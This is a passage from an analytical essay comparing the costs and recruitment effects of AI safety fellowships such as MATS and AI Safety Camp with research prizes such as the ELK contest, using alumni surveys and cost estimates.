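In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. This supports the suggestion, made when the AI Alignment Prize closed, that beginners could help each other if senior researchers had no time to teach them. In a later survey, alumni most often credited MATS with improving their skills (32 people), strengthening their CVs (30), introducing them to other professionals (24) and getting them a reference from a mentor (21). A prize can also strengthen a CV, but a judge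 who has read a few pages can't write the kind of reference that a mentor can after ten weeks.

ALTER's prize for work on Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda tried to combine a contest with a research post. In principle this is a good design, because the contest is a way to find a researcher and the post provides a salary and supervision. But entrants still had to make progress on difficult mathematics before anyone paid them. It is unclear whether the prize led to an appointment.

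### What happens to fellows

Ryan Kidd, who co-founded and runs MATS, reports that 80% of the people who finished before 2025 work on AI safety and 10% have founded organisations or teams. He counted 446 alumni in all. "AI safety" is broader than alignment, since MATS also trains people in governance and security.

The 2024 MATS alumni survey asked about alignment specifically. Of the 72 respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and another 29% did alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. But only 46% of alumni responded. If everyone who didn't respond had left the field, the true share would be about 36%. That is surely too pessimistic, but people who have left have less reason to fill in a survey.

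A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 replies, but the older 2024 survey is a better guide. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer the 2025 survey, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. In the written summary, the share working at AI safety organisations is 50–80% or more, but in the accompanying table it is at least 83% for every cohort. The table also has 94% of the latest cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so it must count nearly everyone in both groups.

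Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used LinkedIn to look up 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships. About 80% of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay produced this figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and called it directional. It may be too high, because the profiles covered perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field may not list an old fellowship.

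The average for all nine fellowships was about the same as the figure for MATS, although some focus on research and others on placing people in jobs. This may mean the people a fellowship selects matter more than what it teaches. The comparison is weak, though, because MATS alumni make up a third of the sample.

Clay also found that 21.5% of the people in the dataset had done more than one fellowship, so the programmes' success figures overlap.

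### Would they have come anyway?

A programme that turns away about 95% of applicants should have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Many of those it accepts are already determined to work in the field. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have joined MATS without a stipend, and people willing to work unpaid for months would probably have looked for another way into the field.

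In the same survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But "possibly" can express considerable doubt, and the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. In answer to another question, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

Some alumni described larger effects. One said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, though they were not sure the change was for the better. Another felt afterwards that they had no place in the AI safety community, and became less involved. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and believes the organisation almost certainly would not exist without MATS. If he is right, MATS's effect on one fellow led to an organisation that now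 employs other researchers, which a count of individual careers would miss.

Kidd emphasises acceleration more than conversion as the purpose of MATS, because training a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and much of the knowledge passes from mentor to apprentice. In his view, most fellows would otherwise have applied for grants, moved to a city with a research community and hoped that a mentor answered their emails. If MATS helped 120 fellows each start useful work six months sooner, the field would gain 60 years of research.

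MATS could learn more by following the applicants it rejected. It already scores and ranks applicants, so it could compare those who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. No such comparison seems to be public. Kidd has also discussed choosing some fellows at random from the strong applicants, but questioned how much MATS would gain from results that took 6 to 18 months to arrive. A survey asking established alignment researchers what first brought them into the field would be quicker and could cover both contests and fellowships.

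### AI Safety Camp

The best attempt to estimate conversion concerns AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams with a mentor for a few weeks. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research looked up 101 attendees of three camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting work that grew out of their camp project. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, leaving eight of the 101 (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

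Arb also surveyed participants from every camp. Four of the 24 who replied said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, while eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp converted nobody who didn't reply, its conversion rate was 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Arb estimated the rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

This figure may be too high. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and one of the converts it describes is a co-founder of Arb. The assessment also set a low bar by counting someone as a new researcher after a single later publication. Still, Arb checked what people had done before the camp and didn't rely only on those who answered a survey. Someone could do the same for contest entrants if the contest organisers released their names.

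The camp was cheap to run, at $60,000–300,000 a year for about 100 participants. Arb Research estimated a cost of $12,000–30,000 for each new researcher, with extremes of $6,000 and $60,000. At the 1.6% conversion rate, the same budgets would mean a cost of about $37,000–187,000 for each new researcher.

### What each recruit costs

Arb Research distinguishes between "push" programmes, which help people through a stage of training, and "pull" programmes, which reward those who have completed it. Fellowships fall into the first group and prizes into the second. The two often reach people at different stages, but an organiser with a limited budget still has to choose between them.

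Kidd put the cost of adding one fellow to MATS at $35,000 for summer 2025 and, in a later appeal, at $40,800 for 2026. Both figures are for expanding an existing programme, so the average cost per fellow is probably higher. At the 2026 price, the $274,000 that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded in the ELK contest would pay for six or seven more fellows.

How MATS and ELK compare depends on how many researchers each produces who would not otherwise have entered the field. The last column of the table gives the share of additional MATS fellows who would have to be such researchers, and stay in the field, for MATS to match ELK's cost.

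| Counterfactual researchers from ELK | ELK's cost for each | Share of MATS fellows needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $274,000 | 15% |
| 5 | $54,800 | 74% |
| 10 | $27,400 | Impossible, since each fellow costs more than this |

If ELK produced only one such researcher, MATS probably did better. To match ELK, 15% of MATS fellows would have to be such researchers, which seems achievable for a programme whose alumni mostly stay in the field. If ELK produced five, it was probably better value for money. To match that with 80% of fellows staying, MATS would need about 93% of those who stayed to be people the field would otherwise have missed. That is hard to believe when 30% of the alumni surveyed would have come unpaid.

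A lot depends on whether ELK produced one researcher or five. Nobody has published the number of entrants, but if the first batch's ratio of people to proposals held throughout, there were about 160, and five researchers would be 3% of them. Applying Arb's range for AI Safety Camp to ELK would give 8 to 16 new researchers, while the 1.6% rate would give two or three, at roughly $100,000 each. The lower rate seems safer to use, because camp participants had a team and a mentor, and some ELK entrants were already alignment researchers. Marks is the only strong candidate so far among the named ELK winners, so a total of five would require four more from the people whose careers nobody has traced.

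The prize money also leaves out the entrants' time. Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20–30 hours reading ARC's report and working on his proposals. If every proposal took that long, entrants spent about 3,900–5,900 hours in total, or two to three working years. His estimate may not be typical, because he had little technical training but had talked about AI safety with Christiano for years, and his total covered more than one proposal. He also said that much of the work felt like leisure, so not all of it took time from something more useful.

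At $30 an hour, the rate MATS paid its fellows in winter 2023–24, those hours would be worth about $118,000–177,000. Adding them would bring ELK's total cost to roughly $390,000–450,000, not counting the time ARC's staff spent reading proposals. The figure for MATS similarly leaves out the time of its mentors, who volunteer.

The ELK contest bought research time fairly cheaply, at about $46–70 in prize money per hour entrants spent, compared with $85–102 per hour for a MATS fellow working full-time for ten to twelve weeks. But it spread those hours over about 160 people, most of whom worked alone for a few days. The same money would have given six or seven MATS fellows a few months each with a mentor.

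### A prize of a billion dollars

Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 how much research a far larger prize might produce. It started with the Millennium Prizes, which since 2000 have offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems. By an earlier estimate, people had spent a million hours on one of them, whether P equals NP. Rethink Priorities multiplied this by seven to get seven million hours over about 20 years.

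In the model's middle case, an alignment prize attracted one-fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours. This would add 5–6% to the model's assumed total of 3.1 million hours already spent on AI safety. A $1 billion prize would cost about $5,700 an hour. If $100 million attracted the same amount of work, the cost would fall to about $570 an hour, or $710 if it attracted 80% as much. In an optimistic case, to which Rethink Priorities gave a 5% chance, the prize attracted 1.75 million hours, and the $100 million version cost $57 an hour, about what ELK paid.

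These costs assume that someone wins. If nobody solved the problem, the funder could keep the money, although Rethink Priorities thought an unclaimed prize might damage the field's reputation. If someone did solve a problem worth a billion dollars, the price per hour would hardly matter. The model is more useful for judging whether a huge prize is a sensible way to buy attention, and even under its middle assumptions, such a prize looks expensive.

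The author spent only about 16 hours on the project and came to doubt the choice of the Millennium Prizes as a starting point. Oliver Zhang had pointed out that those prizes benefit from their standing among mathematicians, which a new alignment prize would lack. The author later thought it would have been better to start with existing prizes in alignment and machine learning. Taking one-fortieth of the Millennium Prizes' total was also a guess, and it would not be surprising if the result were ten times too high or too low.

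Hours are also a poor measure of recruitment. The same 175,000 hours could come from nine people who work on alignment for a decade, or from 8,750 people who each spend 20 hours on it and never return. Rethink Priorities hoped that a few brilliant entrants would develop a longer-term interest, but the model does not estimate how many would.

### Prizes and grants in established sciences

Researchers have measured the effects of prizes more carefully in other sciences. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (2021), Jin, Ma and Uzzi studied more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched topics associated with a prize to similar topics without one, so that fast growth that began before a prize would not be mistaken for its effect.

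Over the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics produced 40% more papers, attracted 37% more new entrants and retained 55% more scientists than the matched topics. Differences in research funding did not explain the growth, which was stronger when the prize was specific to a discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money. The gains in both recruitment and retention are encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a field with a prize.

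Comparisons with scientific prizes are hard to apply to a contest like ELK. Most scientific prizes honour work that other scientists already admire, and scientists take a well-known award as a sign that a topic is respectable and likely to reward their effort. Those who respond usually have the training and salary they need to work on it. Newcomers to an alignment contest attempt a problem before they have that training or salary, and a $5,000 award for a proposal that ARC could still defeat gives outside scientists little evidence about the field's prospects. The conventional honour that one reader proposed when the Alignment Prize ended would be closer to a scientific prize.

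A "new entrant" to a topic may also have come from a nearby part of the same discipline, which helps the winning topic but may leave a neighbouring one with fewer people. Matching topics on past growth has limits too, because prize committees may recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly before its past growth shows it. In that case, some of the later growth would have happened without the prize.

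Early-career grants are a closer parallel to what newcomers experience when they win or lose a prize. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared recent PhDs in the Netherlands who had narrowly won a grant with those who had narrowly missed one. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding. The study found no evidence that the winners received more because the first grant had helped them do better work. Part of the gap arose because those who missed out applied for other grants less often.

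This resembles what the discouraged entrant to the Alignment Prize described. The grant applicants already had doctorates and had come very close to winning, yet rejection still put some of them off. A contest for newcomers may therefore lose some promising researchers as well as gain some, and the yield formula leaves out the losses.
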